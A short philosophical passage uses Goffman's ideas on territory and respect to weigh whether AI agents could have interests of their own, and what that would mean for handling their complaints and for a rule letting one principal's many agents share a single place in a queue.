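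Goffman's account does give one reason for caution, since, as Smith explains, people come to see themselves as full persons partly through the respect others show for their territories. If standing depends on treatment in this way, we cannot determine who has it just by looking at who is currently respected. Diners once talked in front of servants as though nobody were there, but the servants still had claims.

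The servants, however, had wants that did not depend on their employers. Whether any AI system has interests of its own is an open question, and Goffman's work cannot settle it. If some do, a community could no longer deal with an agent's complaint just by asking what its principal had lost, and it would have to reconsider the rule that 300 agents with one principal share a single place in the queue.
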